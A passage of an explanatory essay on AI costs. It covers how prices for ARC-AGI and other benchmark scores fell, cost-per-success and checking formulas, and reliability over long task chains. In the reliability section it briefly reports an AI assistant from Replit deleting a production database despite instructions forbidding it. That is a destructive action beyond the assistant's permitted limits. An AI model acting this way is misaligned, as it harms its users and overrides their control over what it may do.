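The token counts stayed the same, at about 335,000 a puzzle in the cheaper setting and 57 million in the other, so anyone who had recorded them could have recalculated the cost whenever a better price estimate appeared. Such changes are otherwise easy to miss. One row of ARC Prize's table, for 400 public puzzles with 6 samples each, still lists $167 a puzzle, which implies the o1-pro price. At the o3-pro price it would be about $22.

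A list price is also an imperfect measure of what a result cost. It includes any profit the seller makes, and nobody could buy the version of o3 that ARC Prize had tested, because OpenAI released a different one in April 2025.

An error of this size doesn't change the conclusion about the 1,024-sample setting, which was far too expensive at all three prices. It matters more with 6 samples, where an attempt cost between 4 and 40 times the human price, depending on the estimate. A starting figure that is ten times too high puts the forecast off by a year if costs fall tenfold a year, and by more than three years if they only halve each year. Forecasters should therefore give early cost figures for an unreleased model at least a tenfold range.

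### Whether longer tasks need ever higher spending

Some of o3's score came from spending far more on each puzzle. If AI agents' progress on longer tasks also came from higher spending, forecasts based on that progress would be too optimistic about when companies could afford to use the agents. METR graphs this progress using each model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

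In December 2025 Ord tried to answer the question using a METR chart that shows how several models' 50% time horizons grow as spending increases. Ord divided the spending by the horizon to get an hourly cost, which can be compared with an engineer's $120 an hour. A model's horizon grows quickly at first and then levels off. Ord calls the point on its curve with the lowest hourly cost the sweet spot. The saturation point comes later, where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

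Costs at the sweet spots ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 an hour for o3. They were much higher near the ends of the curves, reaching $13 an hour for Grok 4, $120 an hour for GPT-5 on two-hour tasks, and $350 an hour for o3 at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Since a model fails half of the tasks at its 50% horizon, o3's cost per success would be about $700 an hour, not counting the cost of checking the work.

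Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord saw this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, in which case practical uses would fall further behind METR's trend. But the chart covered few models, and METR had estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from those of o1, an older, expensive model. Ord suspected the true costs were several times lower and warned against relying on the comparison with human wages.

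A critic replied in 2026 with a different calculation, based on METR's records of individual runs. For each model, the critic took the successful runs on tasks close to that model's 50% time horizon, estimated their cost from the number of tokens, and divided by the cost of a human doing the same work. For current frontier models, the typical ratio was about 3%, and it had not risen as time horizons grew.

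The critic also argued that Ord's method treats a spending limit as if it were the amount spent. METR's chart shows the horizon a model reaches at each limit on spending per task. A model's 50% horizon depends partly on whether it passes some tasks much longer than that horizon, so the limit has to be high enough for those tasks, although most tasks use only a small part of it. In effect, Ord divided the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours. GPT-5 typically spent $1.29 when it succeeded on tasks of one to two hours, but Ord's method calls for a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon of that length. According to the critic, the method overstates hourly costs by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model.

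This objection is convincing about the level of Ord's figures. But the 3% figure covers only successful runs, and among tasks of the same length, models may succeed mainly on the cheaper ones. The critic acknowledged this and put more weight on the trend than on the level. Including failed runs raised the typical costs of o1-preview, o1 and o3, but made little difference for most other models.

The critic also ran a separate test that avoids part of the problem, counting a run as a success only if it also cost less than a set fraction of the human price. The horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months whether the limit was a quarter of the human price, a thirty-second of it, or absent. If higher spending had been driving the trend, the strict limit should have slowed it.

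Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, drew the distinction behind this test in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. If a model does a two-hour task for twice the price of a one-hour task, the cost ratio stays the same, because a person would also charge twice as much. Progress of this kind can continue without making AI less competitive. Progress that requires spending a larger share of the human price on the same task can't continue for long before the person becomes cheaper. Running o3 with 1,024 samples instead of 6 was an example. Greenblatt suspected that most of the progress in 2025 was of the sustainable kind, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The article's curves use invented data, so they illustrate the distinction but are not evidence for that view.

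In *The Scaling Series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord replies to those who point to METR's rising trend that a benchmark which ignores cost may keep improving through higher spending. He expects an appreciable slowdown from 2027 rather than in 2026. It would show up in time horizons measured at a fixed cost ratio. So far, those measurements support the people who cite the rising trend, at least for software tasks.

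Neither side counts the cost of checking, which may well be the largest item. If an attempt costs 3% of the human price and half of all attempts succeed, each success costs 6% of the human price on average. If each check costs another 27%, as on GDPval, the figure rises to (3% + 27%) ÷ 0.5 = 60%. Tasks with cheap automatic tests avoid most of this cost, so AI should become economical for them much sooner.

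Longer tasks also cost more per success because agents fail at them more often. *Agent economics* argues that the cost per success grows exponentially with the length of the task, while the human price grows only in proportion to it. Suppose an attempt costs a thirty-second of the human price and the success rate halves with every hour of task length. For a task of *t* hours, the AI's cost per success divided by the human price is then 2^*t*/32, which reaches 1 at five hours. Halving the AI's price would move this break-even point only to six hours, while a success rate that halved every two hours would move it to ten. This assumes a failed agent has to start the whole task again. An engineer who can check the work at intermediate stages would lose much less.

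### What a given budget buys

The cost-per-success formula suits tasks with a clear pass or fail. In much research and engineering, people improve something that already works, and the amount of improvement depends on the budget. For such work, METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. Agents usually find the easy gains quickly and then slow down, so an agent achieves more than a person for the same spending below this budget and less above it.

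METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two leading contestants about six of their records. They had spent about 142 hours on improvements that added up to 9.8%. METR combined this with a language model's estimates for the other records and arrived at about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

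Six AI models then started from the record of March 2026, each with up to $10,000 to cover running the model and its experiments. METR reran their solutions many times to separate real improvements from lucky timings. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no real improvement, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four models' horizons ranged from $600 to $3,300. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, made the training about 1.5% faster, whereas $10,000 of human work would have made it about 4% faster. The contest's maintainer judged that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up was worth adopting.

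The result depends heavily on what a 1% gain costs people, which is uncertain. At $1,000, the expenditure horizon of Opus 4.8 would be $120, and at $10,000 it would be $14,400. METR thinks its estimate of human effort is probably too low. It left out about 500 hours that one contestant mentioned spending over the year on thinking and chatting about ideas. Spread over that person's 18 records, those hours come to about 28 each, more than the 24 METR counted for an average record. Forecasters should therefore examine the estimate of human cost as closely as the estimate of AI cost.

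Newer models have done much better on a different set of tasks. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had models design experiments for eight AI research problems while a separate coding agent carried them out. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best expert result on each problem became the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 matched that standard with less than half the computing time (an estimated 2.3-fold advantage, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, including the coding agent, which is about 3% of the $9,123 average for the experts' runs, mostly in salary.

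The problems were unusually easy to check because each came with a fast and accurate score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four problems, two earlier models were only about half as efficient with computing time, relative to the experts, as they had been before, but with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. Still, if agents stay ahead of people at every budget, the two curves never cross and the expenditure horizon has no definite value. METR expected this to happen eventually, and suggested then measuring agents the way one would measure a person, by how much each 1% improvement costs.

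### The cost of setting a system up

So far the sums have left out what a user pays before the first task, such as the cost of adapting a model, connecting it to other software and collecting examples for it to learn from. If these fixed costs are *F* and the system produces *N* successes over its lifetime, each success costs

*F*/*N* + (*c* + *v*)/*p*

In the contract example with a success rate of one half, each good draft saves $58. Even with no maintenance costs, a system that cost $165,000 to set up would have to produce about 2,800 good drafts to pay for itself, and one that cost $1.8 million would have to produce about 30,000.

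Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) used this kind of reasoning in *Beyond AI Exposure* to estimate how much visual work would be worth automating for American firms. Their example is a bakery whose five bakers spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. Each earns $48,000 a year, so automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year. They estimated that a typical system would cost about $1.8 million to build and $243,000 a year to maintain. Even a bare-bones system would cost $165,000 to build and $123,000 a year to maintain, so maintenance alone would cost more than eight times what the bakery would save.

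To get a national figure, "Beyond AI Exposure" identified 414 visual tasks in American businesses, asked people who knew the jobs how accurate a system would have to be, and compared its cost with wages in firms of different sizes. Automation was worthwhile for tasks that accounted for only 23% of the wages paid for visual work. With minimal system costs, the share rose to 49%. If a single system could do a given task for the whole economy, it rose to 88%, because many more users would share the fixed costs.

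These results date from January 2024, use 2022 wages, and assume that a firm has to adapt a vision model to each task. General-purpose models that work without such training can cut *F* sharply, and the study noted that language models transfer between settings better than vision models do. Its percentages are therefore a poor guide to what is affordable now. Scale still matters, because even when no single firm can afford to build its own system, the same firms may be able to afford one sold as a service.

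The 2024 study also considered only systems accurate enough to replace a person at the task. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models firms that can choose how accurate a system to buy. Accuracy gets disproportionately expensive as it approaches perfection, so the cheapest choice is often a system that handles part of the task and leaves the rest to a person. In the model, it is profitable for individual firms to automate about 11% of the labour cost of visual tasks, mostly through partial automation. The share is again much higher when many firms use the same system. A forecaster who asks only when AI will do a whole task for less than a person could miss years in which firms are already paying for AI to do the easier part.

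## Forecasting how fast the price will fall

The annual price factor measures how many times cheaper a fixed level of performance becomes each year. If the factor stays at *f*, a price of *P* falls to *P*/*f*^*t* after *t* years. Setting that equal to the target price and solving for *t* gives the wait until the AI breaks even:

years = ln(price now / target price) / ln(annual price factor)

With 1,024 samples, o3 cost $4,560 per ARC puzzle, while people did the same puzzles for about $5 each. To match the human price, o3's price had to fall 912-fold. That takes about 4.2 years if the price falls by a factor of 5 each year, 3.0 years at a factor of 10, and 1.8 years at a factor of 40.

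The formula covers only the price of running the model, and a person's time for checking the results may cost as much as ever. Under the cost-per-success formula, the AI breaks even when an attempt costs no more than *ph* − *v*, where *p* is the success rate, *h* is the human price and *v* is the cost of a check. In the contract example, with half of the drafts good, the target price is $30 a draft. A model that cost $3,000 a draft would reach it in two years if its price fell by a factor of 10 a year. If only a fifth of the drafts were good, the target would be zero, and no fall in the model's price would be enough.

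### The price of an ARC score after o3

For months after the December 2024 demonstration, nobody could buy the performance OpenAI had shown. The o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model, adapted for chat and other products. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that this model scored only 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at the low reasoning setting and 53% at the medium one. At the high setting it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles. OpenAI said it did not offer the amount of computation used in the demonstration. The 53% score was still the best ARC Prize had recorded for a publicly available model, so a forecaster who looked up the price of an 87.5% score that month would have found none, and could easily have concluded that the demonstration had led nowhere.

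The price then fell much faster than the formula had suggested.

| Date | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Price per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | $26 |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | $0.49 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think Preview | 87.5% | about $44 (presumed) |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
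| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | $1.88 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 |

The November figures come from *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), which had to assume a price for Deep Think. ARC Prize's announcement of the December result, quoted by Willison (2025) in *GPT-5.2*, put the improvement over o3 at about 390-fold in a year. The price for Opus 4.6 is from Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey of work on the benchmark. The last row is ARC Prize's figure, quoted by thezvi in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

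Of these models, Opus 4.6 was the first to match o3's best score for less than $5. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026) is dated 5 February, less than 14 months after the o3 preview. The price had therefore fallen from $4,560 by a factor of more than 400 a year. A forecaster who assumed an annual factor of 10 would have expected to wait until December 2027, and one who assumed 40 would have expected to wait until October 2026. Two weeks after Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the price to about 1/9,000 of the original.

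Vahdati and colleagues attribute most of the 390-fold fall in price to less parallel sampling, and the token counts support this. The o3 preview used about 57 million tokens per puzzle, or 56,000 for each of its 1,024 tries. According to Willison, GPT-5.2 Pro cost $168 per million output tokens, so its $11.64 per puzzle would buy at most about 69,000. The newer model therefore used roughly as many tokens on a whole puzzle as o3 used on a single try. Its tokens cost about twice the $80 per million that ARC Prize now assumes for o3, so the entire saving came from using fewer of them.

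A single o3 attempt cost about $4.45, already less than paying a person. The high cost came from repeating the attempt a thousand times to gain accuracy, which later models no longer needed to do.

A forecaster who had started from the $26 price of o3's cheaper setting would have done better. That price had to fall only 5.2-fold to reach $5, which takes about nine months at a factor of 10 a year. Eleven months after the demonstration, Gemini 3 Pro came within a point of the same score for 49 cents. That 53-fold fall was faster than a factor of 10 a year, but the forecast for reaching $5 would have been wrong by months at most.

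### Measured rates

ARC-AGI-1 is one benchmark, and an unusual one. Researchers have measured how fast prices have fallen on several others, and their estimates range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year, partly because they measured different things.

The highest estimates come from Epoch AI, which in 2025 studied prices per token on six benchmarks. It chose several scores, such as GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. For each score, it listed the models that were the cheapest yet to reach it when they were released, then fitted a line to the logarithms of their prices. The fitted prices fell by factors of 9 to 900 per year, with a median of 50.

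The fastest of these trends rest on little data. The steepest line in Epoch AI's table, for GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, passes through four models released within seven months of 2024, as the price per million tokens fell from $7.50 to $0.12. Compounding that drop over a full year gives a very large annual decline, but Epoch AI doubted that the fastest declines would persist. It also left out reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. A price per token makes these models look cheaper than they are, because they use so many more tokens.

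A year later, Epoch AI was more cautious. In a footnote to *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), it called the earlier figures less than ideal evidence because they ignored reasoning models and were probably unusually vulnerable to distortion by models trained towards the benchmarks. It now estimated that the price fell "very roughly" 5- to 10-fold per year.

That article also compares two models on FrontierMath. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 at its low reasoning setting needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold at a yearly rate. Someone who tracked only the price per token would have thought the work had become more expensive.

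Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, avoided the token problem by estimating the cost of a whole benchmark run. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price available at the time, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They used a regression to estimate how fast the cost fell for models with the same score. They left out of their main sample any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, since a buyer would have little reason to choose it.

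| Benchmark | Annual price factor | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The software estimate is based on only 13 data points, and its interval includes factors below 1, which would mean that prices had risen. This uncertainty matters to forecasters because repairing software is the closest of the three to paid work. When Gundlach and colleagues included every model, the three factors dropped to 3.8, 7.0 and 1.6.

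Prices also fell faster at higher levels of performance. They fell 31-fold a year for models in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest. A level that AI has only just reached may therefore get cheaper quickly at first and more slowly later. Epoch AI's longest series is consistent with this. The price of matching GPT-3's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell 30-fold between November 2021 and March 2023, but only about threefold from December 2023 to October 2024. Across all its data, however, Epoch AI found that prices fell faster after January 2024, even for older levels of performance, so the slowdown is not a general rule.

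More recently, *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a review of language models up to August 2026, described a budget tier of models that matched the previous quarter's best on most professional work, at 20% of the flagship price per token. Compounding that fivefold fall over four quarters to get a 625-fold fall a year would repeat the mistake of extrapolating from a short burst. It would also assume that the cheap models use no more tokens than the expensive ones.

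### Why the best models keep getting more expensive

While the price of reaching a fixed score fell, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose 3- to 18-fold a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues. Both can happen because new models keep raising the record. A company that always buys the best model may therefore see its bills grow even as last year's performance becomes much cheaper.

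Ord had argued that inference costs would remain a burden. Much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. In Ord's view, it helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, which users must pay for on every task. A developer can spread the cost of training over millions of users, but the cost of each run does not fall as users are added.

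Epoch AI agreed that harder tasks often need more steps and that the costs can be large in the short run. But it objected that Ord's comparison included only models that were the best available when released, so the comparison could not show how quickly the price of their performance fell afterwards. This is a good answer for someone who wants to know when a demonstrated ability will become affordable, but less help to someone who needs the newest ability as soon as it exists.

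Rising frontier costs also raise the formula's starting price for new demonstrations. If next year's record-breaking run costs ten times as much as this year's, the human price is the same, and the AI price falls by a factor of 10 each year, the wait after next year's run will be a year longer.

### What makes a fixed level cheaper

One cause of falling prices is distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large model's output. The small model can learn from the large model's good worked solutions and produce similar ones for much less money. Developers have also taught models to reason more briefly. Anthropic, for example, made Claude Sonnet 4 considerably less wordy than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Engineers have found cheaper ways to run the same model, such as speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. This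 is faster than having the large model write them one at a time.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these technical improvements from the effects of better chips and competition. Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run it, so sellers can charge little more than the running cost. The researchers therefore used the fall in open-weight prices to measure technical progress, and attributed the extra fall when they included proprietary models to competition. For chips, they used an outside estimate that better hardware cuts costs by 30% a year, a factor of 1.43.

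For competition mathematics, this divides the total factor of 11.7 into about 1.4 for hardware, 3.3 for algorithms and 2.5 for market competition. For the science questions, the factors are about 1.4, 3.2 and 1.15. "Algorithms" covers every technical improvement except hardware, including distillation and better training data.

The estimate of about 3 for algorithms depends on which models are included. When the researchers included all open-weight models in the science sample, prices fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than hardware improvements alone should have produced. They suggest many developers were aiming for something other than a low price for a given benchmark score, such as speed.

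Some of these causes may last longer than others. Competition can lower prices only until sellers' profit margins reach zero. Epoch AI expects models below some minimum size to be too weak for general work as agents, however well developers distil them. If chips were the only remaining source of savings, the price would take 19 years to fall from $4,560 to $5. If algorithms also kept improving at the estimated rate, it would take about four and a half years.

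### Whether "possible for $1 million" means "cheap soon"

In December 2024, people on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers interested in AI, argued over whether a task that AI can do for $1 million will soon be cheap. At ordinary rates of decline, that would take several years. A price that falls by a factor of 10 each year takes four years to drop from $1 million to $100, and one that falls by a factor of 5 each year takes 5.7 years.

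There are good reasons to expect the price to fall. The people behind a first success usually care about getting the result, and have had little time to make it efficient. Their system's output can serve as training data for a cheaper one, and rivals now know that the task is worth attempting. But some technologies stay expensive, as the supersonic airliner Concorde did. The high price may also reflect work that the task requires, which would leave less waste to remove.

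On ARC-AGI-1, the people who expected a rapid fall in price were right by a wide margin. The price also fell quickly on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles in the same format. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a system by the start-up Poetiq that had Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly revise its answers, which raised the score from 31% to 54% but also raised the price from $0.81 to $31 a puzzle. In December 2025, Poetiq reached 75% on the public puzzles for less than $8 each with GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). By February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77% for $0.96 a puzzle.

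FrontierMath is a better guide to the ordinary case. At the rate seen there, a 912-fold fall in price would take about four years. The price probably fell faster on ARC because the first successes were expensive for a different reason: both used repetition or revision to improve accuracy, and a better model can make much of that unnecessary. A better model would save less on a single long run in which every step is needed. If most of the $1 million goes on laboratory experiments or expert checking, the price trend for AI models applies only to the rest.

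A forecaster can often find out how much of a price comes from repetition by looking for results at other settings. If a system reaches most of its score for a hundredth of the money, as o3 did, the high price is weak evidence of how long the ability will remain unaffordable. Another example is the February 2026 version of Gemini 3 Deep Think, which thezvi reports was a way of running Gemini 3.1 Pro with more computation. It cost $7.17 a puzzle on ARC-AGI-1, about 14 times as much as the ordinary Gemini 3.1 Pro, but scored 96%, two points lower. On ARC-AGI-2, however, the extra spending raised the score from 77% to 84.6%.

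### When the trend misleads

Price trends depend on benchmark scores, which developers can improve without making useful work cheaper. ARC Prize gives models each puzzle as a grid of numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours. Chollet and colleagues noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning nevertheless referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC assigns to those numbers. They concluded that the model had seen a lot of ARC data and that models were now overfitting both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, becoming better at these puzzles than at new problems in general. They could not tell whether developers had done this deliberately or how much it had raised the scores. Some of the fall to 52 cents may therefore apply only to ARC puzzles.

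New puzzles can help show whether a model's score depends on preparation for a benchmark. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules the player has to discover. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored about four times the previous record. But *From BERT to Frontier Agents* reports that on similar puzzles from outside the benchmark, it was statistically tied with two rivals, Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. In one environment, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. A forecaster who wants to apply a price trend to real work should look for cheap models' scores on tasks that their developers could not have prepared for.

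Cheap models can also be more brittle than their scores suggest. Epoch AI warned that heavily distilled models tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks, which would make prices appear to fall faster than they do in practice. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a model called Inkling 2 Small that scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in November 2026, only two points behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2. On ARC-AGI-3, it scored 2.55% and GPT-6.2 scored 100%. A buyer who concluded from the ARC-AGI-1 scores that the two models were nearly interchangeable would have been badly wrong. The gap does not prove that anyone had tuned the small model to the older puzzles, since a harder test should separate strong models from weak ones.

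A model with excellent scores on many benchmarks can still disappoint its users. Gemini 3.1 Pro led several rankings when it came out, but many of the users thezvi quotes preferred other models for programming. One compared it to "a genius who struggles with office work". These are informal impressions, but they describe the kind of work that employers pay for, and for those users, solving the puzzle for 52 cents had not made that work cheaper.

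Prices can also change when running costs do not. Willison notes that OpenAI charged 1.4 times as much per token for GPT-5.2 as for GPT-5.1. A company seeking customers may also sell at a loss for a while. Gundlach and colleagues excluded models with a listed price of zero because they assumed these were promotions. A forecaster who sees a sudden drop can check whether several independent companies charge a similar price for the same open-weight model. If they do, the drop is more likely to reflect lower running costs, and therefore to last.

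For a typical AI task, a reasonable central estimate is that the price falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. A wider range of 3 to 40 allows for slower technical progress and for wasteful first attempts. For o3's 1,024-sample setting, the wider range implies a wait of 1.8 to 6.2 years. For the 6-sample setting, it implies five to 18 months. By the eleventh month, Gemini 3 Pro had come within a point of the 6-sample score for well under $5.

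## Working out how reliable the system must be

Gemini 3.1 Pro answered ARC puzzles correctly in 98% of attempts, at a cost of 52 cents per attempt. That is reliable enough for a puzzle, but a payroll program that got 2% of salaries wrong would soon lose its customers. How reliable a system must be depends on whether anyone notices its failures, how much harm an unnoticed failure does, and how many steps must all succeed.

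### The loss from failures that nobody catches

The cost-per-success formula assumed a check that catches every failure. Suppose instead that the check misses a fraction *m* of failures, and that each missed failure costs *L* on average. Every attempt then carries an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*mL*, and a success costs

(*c* + *v* + (1 − *p*)*mL*) / *p*

For example, a program might enter invoices in a company's accounts for 10 cents each and get 95% of them right, while a clerk charges $3 per invoice. Nobody checks the entries, so *m* is 1. If a typical mistake puts an invoice in the wrong category and costs $20 to fix, each correct entry costs (0.10 + 0.05 × 20) ÷ 0.95 = $1.16, and the program is worth using. But if a typical mistake sends money to the wrong supplier and costs $500, each correct entry costs $26.42, and the clerk is far cheaper.

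Setting the cost equal to the human price *h* gives the success rate at which the program breaks even:

*p* = (*c* + *v* + *mL*) / (*h* + *mL*)

The program must get 87% of the invoices right if a mistake costs $20, and 99.4% if it costs $500. In the $500 case, a cheaper program would hardly help, because even a free one would have to get 99.4% right.

A check can help much more. If someone spends $1 looking over each entry and catches 90% of the mistakes, the cost falls from $26.42 to $3.79 when each mistake costs $500. When each mistake costs $20, the same check raises the cost slightly, from $1.16 to $1.26, so the company would do better to skip it.

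The checked program's $3.79 is still more than the clerk's $3 fee, but clerks make mistakes too. If the clerk gets 1% of the invoices wrong and nobody notices, a correct entry by hand costs ($3 + 0.01 × $500) ÷ 0.99 = $8.08, which makes the checked program cheaper. A forecaster who compares an AI system with a person who never makes mistakes will predict that people adopt it later than they actually do.

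A low average loss can also hide the risk of a rare disaster. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe how an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. A company that could not survive its worst loss has to limit the chance of that loss separately. American aviation regulators, for instance, aim for at most one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours.

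Who bears the loss also matters. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that firms can profit from using AI output without checking it when other people pay for some of the damage. To predict what a firm will do, a forecaster should therefore count only the losses that fall on the firm, including lawsuits and lost customers. They also observe that the first popular uses of AI, such as chat, images and short pieces of code, produced results that people could check in seconds. Mathematical proofs are also easy to check when they are written in a form that a computer can verify.

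### Long chains of steps

If a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *s*, and any failure ruins the result, the whole task succeeds with probability *sⁿ*. At 99% per step, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99^100). Raising that to 90% requires about 99.9% per step, or a tenth as many failures. A demonstration of a single step can therefore look almost perfect even when the system would usually fail at the full task.

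The rule assumes that steps fail independently and that failures can't be corrected. If an agent notices and corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, and a 100-step task succeeds about 90% of the time. Forecasters therefore need to know both how often a system makes mistakes and how often it corrects them.

Checks along the way have a similar effect. An agent that works at 99% per step and discovers a failure only at the end of a 100-step task will take about 273 steps, on average, for each success. If a test after every tenth step catches any failure, so that the agent has to redo only those ten, the average drops to about 111. Software suits agents partly because engineers can often run such tests automatically. Redoing steps doesn't fix a mistake that can't be undone, such as an email sent to a customer.

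### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers often give a system several tries at the same task. They write pass@k for the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds, and pass^k for the chance that all of them do. If every try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^k = *p*^*k*

A system that succeeds 80% of the time has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, but only a 33% chance of succeeding five times in a row. A company filming a promotional video needs only one success, while a customer who gives the system the same job every weekday needs all five.

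The gap is smaller if a system always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each task in the mixed group had an even chance of success, the agent would succeed on 50% of all tasks with one try. With six tries, it would succeed at least once on 66% and every time on 34%. If every task had an even chance, the six-try figures would be 98% and 2%. An employer would prefer an agent like the GPT-5 one, because a few trial runs would show which tasks to hand over.

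### The robot hand that solved a Rubik's cube

In October 2019 OpenAI released a video of a robot hand solving a Rubik's cube. An ordinary program worked out which faces to turn. The new achievement was handling the cube. A neural network trained entirely in simulation moved the hand's five fingers to turn the faces and flip the cube without dropping it.

In the ten trials OpenAI's paper reports for the best version, the hand succeeded 60% of the time on scrambles that took 15 quarter turns to undo, and 20% of the time on the hardest scrambles, which take 26. Two successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Sensors inside the cube also helped the hand by reporting the angles of the cube's faces. With cameras alone, the hand did not complete the hardest scramble in any of ten trials.

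The chain rule explains much of the difference between the easier and harder scrambles. A 60% success rate over 15 turns implies about 96.7% per turn. At that rate, the hand would complete 26 turns about 41% of the time. The observed 20% is lower, but with only ten trials the difference could easily be luck. To solve the hardest scrambles 99% of the time, the hand could fail only about once in 2,600 turns, compared with about once in 17 at the observed 20% success rate.

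OpenAI's researchers also put a rubber glove on the hand, tied two of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and prodded the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. They had not trained the network for any of this, but the hand still managed most of the turns, though less well than usual. That is good evidence that training in simulation can prepare a robot for unfamiliar conditions. But the hand failed most attempts at the hardest scrambles even when undisturbed, so it was not dependable.

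The hand never became a product. In 2021 OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba confirmed that the company had disbanded its robotics team and said that progress was faster in fields with more data. OpenAI later returned to robotics.

In 2026, companies mostly pay for robot hands to do simpler work than solving a Rubik's Cube, such as picking up parcels with suction cups, moving crates and loading parts into machines. Amazon's Vulcan, a warehouse robot with a sense of touch introduced in 2025, puts goods on shelves and takes them off again. Amazon said Vulcan could handle about 75% of the types of item in its warehouses and could ask a person for help when it could not move something. A humanoid robot from the company Figure spent much of 2025 loading sheet-metal parts for welding at a BMW factory in South Carolina, with a target of placing more than 99% of them correctly. These jobs need only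 a few movements at a time, whereas the hardest Rubik's Cube scramble needed 26 turns without a serious mistake. A dropped parcel or a crooked part is also easy to notice.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

Forecasters can use METR's time horizons to compare the same model at different levels of reliability. METR runs an agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that relates its success rate to how long the tasks take skilled people. The agent's 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve shows it succeeding 50% and 80% of the time.

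The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon. In August 2025, GPT-5's horizons were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). After correcting a mistake in its analysis in March 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The 80% horizon of the most advanced model early that year was about an hour and ten minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November, public models had reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. If the 80% horizon is still between a tenth and a fifth of the 50% horizon, it is now between about two and a half and five hours.

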